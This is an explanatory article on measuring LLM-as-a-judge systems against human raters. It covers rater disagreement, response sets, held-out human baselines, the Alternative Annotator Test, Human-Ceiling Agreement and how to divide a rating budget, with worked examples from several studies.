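A judge can be tested against an unambiguous answer only when one exists, as it does for the area of a triangle. Some researchers argue that several ratings can be right at once for criteria such as helpfulness or toxicity. In their view, pooling the ratings into one label discards real information, and a limit calculated from that label measures the wrong thing. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups items by how much people agreed on them and reports that, when raters disagree, pooled labels often make LLM judges appear to match or surpass people.

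### Why raters disagree

Suppose a company asks four people whether the comment "Nice work, genius", posted under a photo of a collapsed shelf, is toxic. The first is tired, misses the sarcasm and answers no, but would answer yes on a second look. The next two read it carefully and still disagree, because one considers any mockery of a stranger toxic and the other applies the word only to abuse. The fourth thinks both answers are reasonable and picks one because the form allows only one.

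Clearer instructions and shorter sessions reduce careless errors like the tired rater's. They do not help with the two raters who hold different standards and would give the same answers next week. The undecided rater might change answers next week, which looks like carelessness in the data although the rater made no mistake. A form that accepts several answers can therefore separate indecision from carelessness in a way that repeating the question cannot.

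In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that how much rater disagreement is noise depends on the task. Counting how often the name Susan appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. When raters identify sexist or political language, they draw on their own beliefs and experiences, so much of their disagreement is information about the people who will use the product. Raters still make careless errors on such tasks, and Kraus and Kroll reject the view that every rating is equally valid.

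They also warn against forcing agreement with ever stricter rules. They describe a case in which UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence and focused on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that, so the high agreement did not make the labels useful.

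When people hold different standards, a pooled label also depends on who is on the panel. If 55% of a population would call a comment toxic, a majority of five randomly chosen people will call it toxic only 59% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake. Researchers collected 100 ratings per item for parts of SNLI and MNLI, two sets of sentence pairs. The majority label differed from the original one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

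### What a forced choice hides

The table shows two invented groups of 100 raters who judge the same comment. In group A, everyone has a firm opinion. In group B, most people find both answers reasonable and pick one at random when they have to choose.

| Number of raters who | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| find only "toxic" reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| find only "not toxic" reasonable | 40 | 0 |
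| find both reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| choose "toxic" if they can give one answer | 60 | 60 |
| choose "not toxic" if they can give one answer | 40 | 40 |
| accept "toxic" if they can give both | 60 | 100 |
| accept "not toxic" if they can give both | 40 | 80 |

When each person gives one answer, the two groups' answers look identical, so every measure of agreement calculated from them is the same. A judge that answers "toxic" agrees with 60% of the raters in each group, and no single answer can do better. The remaining 40% disagreement is real in group A, where 40 people reject the judge's answer, but in group B nobody rejects it, and the disagreement arises only because the form allows one answer per person.

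Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, developed a model of this problem. Rating indeterminacy is their term for a criterion that leaves room for several reasonable interpretations, so that a rater may consider more than one rating correct. They call all the ratings that one person finds acceptable for an item a response set. The model describes how response sets turn into the single answers that researchers usually collect:

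O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of raters with each response set, and its spread reflects differences in standards. E adds careless errors, which change some of the sets. F describes how raters with several acceptable ratings pick one, and O is the resulting share of raters who choose each option. In group B, without careless errors, the share choosing "toxic" is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. The 0.5, which comes from F, is the share of undecided raters who pick "toxic".

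Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without careless errors, nobody can recover θ from O unless each rater can have only one acceptable option. They therefore recommend first writing the task to meet that condition, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe", or a "tie" when raters compare two outputs. Where that is impossible, they recommend asking raters to select every option that could reasonably apply.

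### Choosing a judge by response sets

Guerdan and colleagues then tested whether the way of measuring agreement changes which judge a developer would select. They compared four kinds of measure:

- Measures that use the most common single answer for each item, including the share of matching labels, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.
- Measures that compare how people's single answers divide among the options with how the judge's answers divide over repeated runs.
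- Coverage, which checks whether the judge's answer is among those that enough raters accept.
- The mean squared error between people's and the judge's acceptance rates, which is the measure they recommend.

Suppose a judge accepts "toxic" in 90% of its runs and "not toxic" in 40%. Its squared error is (1.0 − 0.9)² + (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.17 for group B and (0.6 − 0.9)² + (0.4 − 0.4)² = 0.09 for group A, so the recommended measure distinguishes the two groups.

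The experiments covered nine commercial LLMs and 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of online comments, the factual accuracy of summaries and the quality of dialogue. Each LLM rated every item ten times with a prompt that allowed one answer and ten times with a prompt that allowed several. For each measure, Guerdan and colleagues picked the judge with the best result and examined how well it did the practical jobs of deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

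Judges selected by the usual methods did up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. When judges rated the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a measure that compares distributions of single answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On SNLI, however, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa also gave the most accurate estimate.

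Such reversals happen partly because LLMs differ in how they choose when they can give only one answer. For fluency, a judge that had picked the negative answer would also accept the positive one with a probability of about 10% to 53%, depending on the LLM. Two judges can therefore accept the same ratings but give different single answers, and their kappa scores will then differ as if one judge were better than the other.

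The main weakness is that the datasets contained only single answers from the human raters, not response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this share over the range they had observed in LLMs. When it was below about 20% to 30%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that compares distributions of single answers, worked nearly as well as response sets. They also deliberately picked toxicity comments on which people disagreed. The 31% is therefore the worst case under plausible assumptions, and how often developers lose that much depends on human behaviour that the study did not measure.

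Collecting response sets for a whole dataset may not be necessary. In the experiments, a small sample of items with both single answers and response sets was enough to estimate how the two relate, and selecting judges with this estimate worked almost as well as selecting them with full information.

### Why agreement among LLM judges is not enough

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among LLM judges is a good reason to trust them when there is no correct answer to check against. Three people and five LLMs (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages.

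The table shows average correlations between individual raters. Task quality covers requirements that a rater can check, while Mukherjee and colleagues classify the other two criteria as subjective.

| Criterion | Two people | Two LLM judges | LLM judge and person | Last figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
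| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective criteria, the LLM judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. To see how this can happen, suppose 36% of the variation in each person's scores comes from an opinion that people share, and the rest is individual. Suppose also that 12% of the variation in each LLM judge's scores comes from that same opinion, 24% comes from something only the LLMs share, such as a preference for textbook completeness, and 64% is individual. Two people's scores then have a correlation of 0.36, and so do two judges' scores. A judge's scores and a person's scores have a correlation of √(0.12 × 0.36), or about 0.21, which is almost exactly the measured value for linguistic acceptability.

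Averaging the scores of many judges removes the 64% that is specific to individual judges but keeps the 24% that only the LLMs share. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this by comparing panels of different sizes with the average of two human raters. The table converts their results to correlations and includes the third human rater's correlation with the same average. The figures for an unlimited panel are extrapolations.

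| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited panel | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Two LLM judges were enough to beat one person on task quality. On the other criteria, even five judges did not match one person, despite the advantage of averaging. The remaining gap on hallucinations is small, and a panel of different models might close it.

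The division into objective and subjective criteria is also less clear than it appears from the figures. Only one of the three criteria counts as objective, but whether an answer contains invented facts is arguably checkable too. Raters may have disagreed about hallucinations because they did not know the facts. The results are strong evidence that LLM judges can share an opinion that people do not, but weaker evidence that subjectivity is the cause.

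On a second set of questions, about health, LLM judges choosing the better of two answers still agreed more with each other (average kappa 0.445) than with people (0.128). In the examples that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the judges rewarded medical completeness, while people cared more about whether care was affordable and the answer was reassuring. The dataset does not identify individual human raters, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed with each other, and some of the gap may come from inconsistent human ratings. Showing a judge examples that people had rated improved its scores on this set more than other forms of training did, but their correlation with human ratings was still only 0.184.

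Disagreement among LLM judges is more informative than their agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models on human-labeled texts. In the more reliable datasets, the models' agreement with another human rater averaged 0.89 on texts that two people had labeled the same way and 0.66 on texts they had labeled differently. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because another rater's label is also harder to predict when people disagree. But on the texts people labeled differently, the models also disagreed more with each other, and most changed their answers more often when the prompt changed slightly.

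A developer can use such disagreement to decide which items people should examine. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances, and the more they disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was. Models from different providers disagreed far more than models from the same provider. Prompting a model to imitate individual experts produced little variation, so a panel of personas is a poor substitute for a panel of different models. Items on which all the models agree still need spot checks, because the models may share a bias.

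### Predicting the distribution of ratings

Another approach is to have the judge predict the distribution of people's ratings. For the comment about the shelf, it might predict that 60% of raters would choose "toxic" and 40% would not. A judge's ordinary probabilities are a poor guide to how raters will split, because they express the model's confidence in its own answer. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which LLMs generally struggled to predict human disagreement across several tasks.

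*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains a model's parameters so that its probabilities match the distribution of human ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the model's internal state while it judges an item. A small added component uses one layer's state and the judge's initial ratings to compute a correction, which it adds to that state. The remaining layers turn the corrected state into new probabilities.

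Lyu and colleagues train this component on every individual rating instead of the average. For ordered scales, they use the ranked probability score, a penalty that grows as the judge's probability moves further from the rating a person gave. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% to the ratings 1, 2 and 3. The cumulative probabilities are 0.2 for a rating of at most 1 and 0.5 for at most 2. If a person gives a 3, both should have been 0, so the penalty is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. If a person gives a 1, both should have been 1, so the penalty is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. The average penalty over all raters is lowest when the judge's probabilities equal the actual shares of the ratings, so predicting only the most common rating does not reduce it.

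They tested the method on 14 benchmarks and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and actual distributions. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and about 0.46 if people are evenly split between two answers and the judge is certain of one. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted judge | 0.565 |
| Best adjustment of the output probabilities alone | 0.377 |
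| Correction inside the model | 0.352 |
| Training the model's parameters | 0.338 |

Adjusting only the output probabilities achieved most of the improvement, so a developer may not need the more complicated methods. No method is likely to reach a distance of zero, because many items have only a few ratings. If a population is evenly split between two answers and three people rate each item, even a judge that correctly predicts 50% for each answer will have an average distance of about 0.21 from their ratings.

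Predicting the distribution also improved agreement by a conventional measure, raising the average correlation with people's mean scores from 0.449 to 0.579 across 11 benchmarks with ordered scales. In another test, on two datasets where people had rated 10% of the items, combining their ratings with the corrected judge's predictions made estimates for the whole dataset as precise as 38% to 39% more human ratings would have.

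Lyu and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method requires access to a model's internal state, which providers of closed models do not offer. It also requires human ratings for each new criterion, because a correction learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to others. A more basic limitation is that the training data contain one answer per person. A judge trained on them can learn that a comment divides raters 60 to 40, but it would need response sets to learn whether those raters resemble group A or group B.

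### When a decision needs one label

The strongest practical objection is that a product often requires a yes-or-no decision. A filter must show a comment or hide it, and a developer must release a model or hold it back. If someone has to reduce the ratings to a single label anyway, a majority vote is simple and easy to explain. Critics can also argue that calling a criterion indeterminate excuses bad instructions, and that asking for several ratings per item makes the raters' work harder.

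Defenders of distributions reply that needing one decision does not justify recording only one label. A majority vote sets the threshold at 50% for every use, although different uses need different thresholds. If a children's website considers it three times as bad to show a comment to someone who finds it toxic as to hide it from someone who finds it acceptable, it should hide any comment that more than 25% of its readers would find toxic, because 1/(1 + 3) is 25%. A forum for adults with the opposite weighting should hide a comment only if more than 75% would find it toxic. If 40% of readers find a comment toxic, the children's website should hide it and the adult forum should keep it, but a majority label would keep it on both.

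The reply is convincing for criteria on which careful people disagree. It is less convincing when raters can check the answer, because most of their disagreements are then mistakes, and a majority vote removes many of them. Clearer instructions are also worth trying first, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, if the new rules still describe what users care about.

Developers who keep the individual ratings must still decide whose ratings should count. A toxicity filter that matches the views of graduate students may work poorly for readers of a forum for teenagers, even if it accurately predicts the students' disagreements. Kraus and Kroll therefore argue that developers should train and evaluate such systems on ratings that represent the preferences of the people who will use them.

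## Measuring a judge against a fair human baseline

A judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other without being better than any of them. To find out whether a judge has reached human level, a researcher therefore has to give a person the same test. Many studies instead compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of all the human ratings, but compare each person with other individuals. The judge's test is easier because pooling cancels much of the random error in the ratings.

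The code readability data in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* show how misleading this can be. Nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, while the students had an alpha of 0.23 with one another, so the judge seemed to outperform them. To test the students the same way, the researchers compared each student's ratings with the median of the other eight and combined the results. This held-out human baseline was 0.40, higher than the judge's 0.28.

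The calculation used for the ICLR reviewers predicts a jump of this size. A correlation of 0.23 between two students implies one of about 0.40 between a student and the average of the other eight. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation applies to correlations with averages and the researchers used alpha and medians. By the same calculation, a judge as good as one student would have a correlation of 0.41 with the average of all nine, and would appear to be 0.18 better than the students if compared with the 0.23 between two students.

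Another fair comparison treats the judge as a tenth rater, without pooling. Mistral Large's alpha with a single student averaged 0.11, while alpha between two students averaged 0.18. People were ahead in both fair comparisons, but neither difference was statistically significant with only 124 pieces of code. The judge's apparent lead therefore disappears in a fair comparison, but the data don't prove that it was worse than a student.

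### Results for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5

The researchers applied the held-out baseline to two more sets of ratings. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of computer code. In the other, six people rated 400 commit messages, in which programmers say what they changed in the code and why. The table shows each judge's alpha with the pooled label. The older judge is the one that did best in each dataset's original study: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

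| Task and criterion | Held-out human | Older judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
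| Python summaries, fluency | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All the judges did worse than the held-out human on every criterion, and for the three newer models all 27 differences were statistically significant. The newer models were also not consistently better than the older judges. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than the older judge on four of the nine criteria, and the other two newer models did better on two each.

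The second result is less surprising given that the original studies had picked the older judges because they did best on these same ratings, which gave them an advantage, and that the newer models received the old prompts word for word. GPT-5.5's −0.01 for conciseness may reflect scores placed wrongly on the scale as well as poor ordering, and the researchers did not test whether rescaling would have helped.

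The judging system's design also mattered. CodeVisionary, in which several copies of a model write separate reports and then negotiate a score, reached 0.52 on readability with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. It roughly matched the human baseline on conciseness but scored only 0.02 and 0.09 on fluency.

### Grouping items by human agreement

A single figure for a whole dataset can hide where a judge fails. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed grouping items by how much people agree on them. It applied this to MNLI, in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and its verdict on each item was the most common of 20 answers. The table shows alpha for one half of the data.

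| Human labels | Share of items | Between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The grouping shows that the judge often missed the answer on items that everyone found clear. It appears to match people overall because its apparent lead on the disputed items made up for this. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern when Mistral Large scored the coherence of summaries. The model's alpha with the median expert rating was 0.49 overall, close to the 0.55 between experts, but only 0.35 on summaries that all three experts had rated the same.

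They also recommend plotting the ratings. Mistral Large never gave a summary a 1 and almost never a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median human rating of 5. For criteria that depend on taste, they also group the items by median human rating and measure how far the distribution of the judge's ratings in each group differs from that of all the individual human ratings. This shows whether the judge uses the scale as people do, but it can miss errors on single items.

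The judge's lead on disputed items needs a different explanation, because even random answers can produce such a lead. The two teachers disagreed on 18 of 100 essays, so their agreement on those 18 is zero. A coin toss between their two answers would match each teacher on about half of the 18 and so seem to beat both. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where a random labeller appeared to do better than people when enough items were disputed.

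### A human in the judge's place

A held-out baseline does not solve this problem. A third teacher, no better than the other two, would also agree with each of them on about half of the 18 essays. Choosing items because certain raters disagree lowers those raters' agreement by construction, but has no such effect on raters whose scores were not used in the choice.

The effect was large for the code summaries. On the few summaries that all three raters scored differently for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The held-out human baseline was close to zero in both languages, and the judge's lead of 0.43 was statistically significant.

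*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested whether this lead meant anything by putting a human in the judge's place. It treated each of the three raters in turn as the judge, used the other two to pick the disputed summaries, form the pooled label and supply the human baseline, and then averaged the results. The human "judge" led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested on the same summaries against the same two raters, led by 0.26 and 0.30. Since the method gives even an ordinary human rater a large lead, a model's lead can't show that it is better than human raters.

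The commit messages had six raters, which allows a cleaner check. Three raters pick the disputed messages and the other three provide the pooled label and the baseline, so no rater's disagreement both selects a message and lowers the baseline score. The researchers averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three raters. The table shows the effect on GPT-4's lead in judging how well disputed messages explained the reason for a change.

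| Comparison | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| Judge with pooled label, people with each other | 0.24 |
| Both with a pooled label | 0.06 |
| Both with a pooled label, separate raters pick the messages | 0.03 |

Most of GPT-4's lead came from the unequal targets, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with single raters instead of a pooled label, though the same raters had picked the messages in that comparison.

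Selecting items on which all raters agree has the opposite effect and makes the judge look worse, because the human score is again fixed by definition, this time at 1.00. When the researchers used five raters to select the commit messages with full agreement and tested the sixth rater on them, human agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse on both. But on readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the least disputed code fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. Grouping items by agreement is therefore useful for finding where a judge fails, but the raters who define the groups should not also supply the human score.

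### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer often needs a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a statistical test for this. It has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. For labels, this means agreeing with more of them. For numerical scores, it means a smaller typical distance from theirs. Ties count in favour of both.
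3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's share because the judge is cheaper, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result. If it is, the judge wins against this rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

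Suppose the judge comes closer on 20 of 100 items, the rater on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge's share is 75% and the rater's is 80%. With n items, d as the rater's share minus the judge's, and s as the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, the test statistic is

t = (d − ε)/(s/√n)

Here d is 0.05 and s is about 0.67. With an allowance of 0.2, t is −0.15/0.067, or about −2.2. If the judge had no advantage after the allowance, a t that low would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. With an allowance of 0.1, t is about −0.7 and the judge does not win.

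Comparing the judge with several raters increases the chance that it wins at least once by luck, so Calderon and colleagues use a stricter threshold than the usual 5% for each rater. With three raters, a p-value of 1.4% counts as a win if the p-value for at least one other rater is 1.4% or lower.

Unlike the usual comparison, the test is fair because it compares the judge and the held-out rater with the same people on the same items. But the example shows that a judge can win while being slightly worse than the rater. Passing means the judge is good enough given what it saves, so the result depends on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their data, nearly every judge passed when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05. A developer should therefore choose the allowance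 before seeing the results and publish it with them.

The test needs at least three raters, since with two it only shows which of them the judge resembles more. It also needs at least 30 items for the t-test to work. In practice, 50 to 100 items were usually enough with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. A judge that is clearly better than the raters needs fewer.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, though sometimes only with examples in the prompt. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset. When the models assessed photographs of skin lesions, they all passed on colours but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. Developers should therefore test each criterion separately.

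A pass can be misleading if the raters were careless, because the judge is then compared with poor ratings, so a study should report how well the raters agreed. A pass can also be misleading if most of the ratings are the same. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed on that criterion, although its scores across all criteria had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare ratings more weight in such cases.

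### Human-Ceiling Agreement

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), a score for how close a judge comes to human raters, which a pass or fail result does not show. A score of 0 means the judge does no better than random scoring, and 1 means it agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. HCA compares the judge with individual ratings, so it needs no pooled label, and it gives more weight to items on which people agree.

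The calculation uses three average distances for each item i:

- C_i is the distance between two people's ratings.
- D_i is the distance between the judge's rating and a person's.
- R_i is the distance between a random rating and a person's, where the random rating is drawn from all the human ratings in the dataset.

The weight of an item is

w_i = max(0, R_i − C_i)

and the score is

HCA = Σ w_i(R_i − D_i) / Σ w_i(R_i − C_i)

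Suppose three people rate three items from 1 to 5, and each rating is equally common in the dataset as a whole. The judge gives the first two items a 4.

| Human ratings | Between people (C) | Random (R) | Weight (w) | Judge (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | not needed |

On the third item, people's ratings are further from each other than random ratings would be from theirs, so the item has zero weight and the judge's rating of it does not affect the score. The judge's weighted improvement over random scoring is 2 × (2 − 1) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.33), or 2.67. People's weighted improvement is 2 × (2 − 0) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.67), or 4.44. The score is 2.67/4.44, or 0.60.

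If the judge had given the first item a 5, its score would have been 4.67/4.44, or 1.05. The extra 0.05 would have come from the second item, where a 4 is closer to the three ratings, on average, than those ratings are to each other. Any judge that reliably gives the most typical rating raises its score this way, even if that rating is wrong. A score above 1 therefore shows that a judge is close to these raters, not that it judges better than they do.

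Scores above 1 occurred mainly where the measure was least informative. On readability, CodeVisionary scored 1.13 and the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 1.01. The students disagreed so much about readability that random ratings were almost as close to the students' ratings as those were to one another. To detect such cases, the researchers divided the average weight by the average distance between people. The result was 0.19 for readability and 2.30 for the content of Java summaries, so differences between judges are much less informative on readability.

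The weighting also gives disputed items little influence on the score. Half of the commit messages rated for how well they explain a change are disputed, but they get only 17% of the weight. For some criteria, disputed items get almost none. A developer who cares about these items has to report results on them separately.

### Naming the panel

A fair baseline depends on who the raters are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with the three experts and five crowd workers who had rated the same 1,600 summaries for SummEval. The table shows correlations averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

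| Panel | Judge and panel | One rater and the rest of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Crowd workers | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The same judge scores look fairly good against the experts' ratings and useless against the crowd workers'. Each crowd worker agreed well with the other four, so they were not simply careless. From the smallest to the largest of six Qwen models, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.053. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge did.

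Narayanan found one likely reason to prefer the experts for this purpose. Differences among the 16 systems that wrote the summaries accounted for about 27% of the variation in the experts' average ratings, but only 1% in the crowd workers', which is what chance would produce. The crowd workers' ratings depended more on the article and can't show which system writes better summaries. High reliability doesn't rule out this problem, because people can agree consistently about something irrelevant to the question.

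However, the experts' baseline of 0.76 is probably too high, because they could see each other's earlier scores when they rated the summaries a second time. Their alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. A judge that can't see those scores doesn't get this help, so a held-out baseline is fair only if people rate independently.

### More raters or more items

A developer who can afford 600 human ratings could collect one rating for each of 600 items, or ratings from six people for each of 100 items. Which is better depends on what the ratings are for.

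To rank systems by their average scores, more items are usually better. Let a be the variance in quality between items and b the variance of the raters' random errors. With N items and K ratings per item, the error variance of a system's average score is

(a + b/K)/N = (Ka + b)/(NK)

The budget fixes the total number of ratings, NK, so the error is smallest when each item is rated once (K = 1). If a and b are both 1, the standard error is 0.058 with 600 items rated once each and 0.108 with 100 items rated six times each.

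*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion for translation. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and repeatedly drew smaller studies from them to see which designs gave the same ranking each time. For a fixed budget, they recommend one rating per item, though they warn that other tasks may need more. The formula ignores differences in how strict raters are, which could lower the scores of a system whose translations mostly go to strict raters. The paper therefore recommends that the same person rate every system's translation of a given document, and that all raters do an equal share of the work.

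One rating per item cannot provide a human baseline, because there is no second rater to compare with the first. It also makes the target noisier, which lowers the correlation that even a perfect judge can reach. If the ratings of a single item vary as much as true quality varies between items, the formula in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives a limit of 0.71 with one rating per item, 0.87 with three and 0.95 with ten. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates this limit when some items have noisier ratings than others. A developer can use the estimate to tell whether a low correlation is due to the judge or to the ratings.

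More raters also help when a study compares whole distributions of ratings or exact distances between scores. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated ratings based on real datasets to test when a study could tell an ideal model from a slightly worse one. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, a study that measured the average distance between the model's and people's mean scores needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect the difference.

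In the same simulations, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item when the measure was the share of items on which one model came closer to people than the other. Homan and colleagues explain that an extra rating shifts an item's mean a little, which always changes the models' distance from it but seldom changes which model is closer. For example, if the two models' errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12 and the first rises to 0.11, the first model is still closer.

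Many calculations of this kind underestimate how much data a study needs because they treat all ratings as independent. But one person usually rates many items, and a strict rater lowers the scores of all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this on social media comments that the same raters had scored in batches of 20. They found that 500 ratings were enough to distinguish two models by accuracy when the simulation ignored the batches, but 2,500 were needed when it accounted for them. A study can make this correction only if it records who gave each rating.

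The best number of raters also varied by measure. For the comments in batches, Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per item was best for accuracy, which uses only the most common label, and 20 were best for the average distance between distributions. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, the best numbers were 40 and 100, respectively.

A developer who wants both a tested judge and a ranking of models can split the budget. Part of it pays several people to rate a modest set of items to test the judge, and the rest pays for single ratings of many new items. Six raters are a good target for the first set, because three can then identify the disputed items while the other three provide the human baseline.

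### A measuring procedure

Together, these results suggest the following procedure for comparing a judge with people:

1. Choose raters who suit the question, and describe them in the report. For medical answers, these might be doctors if accuracy matters most, or patients if clarity does.
2. Give the people and the judge the same items, instructions, scale and options. If people can declare a tie, the judge must be able to as well. If several ratings could be correct, let both select every acceptable one. Compare one run of the judge with one person, and report an average over several runs separately.
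3. Collect independent ratings from at least three people per item, and preferably six or more. Use at least 100 items if possible. With 100 items and an agreement of 80%, the 95% margin of error is already about 8 percentage points.
4. Keep every individual rating, with a code for the person who gave it.
5. Leave out each rater in turn. Compare that rater and the judge with the pooled label of the same remaining raters, then average the results over all raters. Using the same remaining raters matters most in small panels, where a median of three is noticeably steadier than a median of two.
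6. Report the results for all items and for groups with high, medium and low human agreement, along with the size of each group. Let one set of raters define the groups and another supply the baseline. With fewer than six raters, put a human in the judge's place to see how large a lead the selection produces by itself.
7. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the judge and the held-out human. To do this, draw items at random with replacement, recalculate both figures and repeat the process a few thousand times. If the items come in clusters, such as several summaries of one article, draw whole clusters. If only a few people did the rating, draw raters at random as well.
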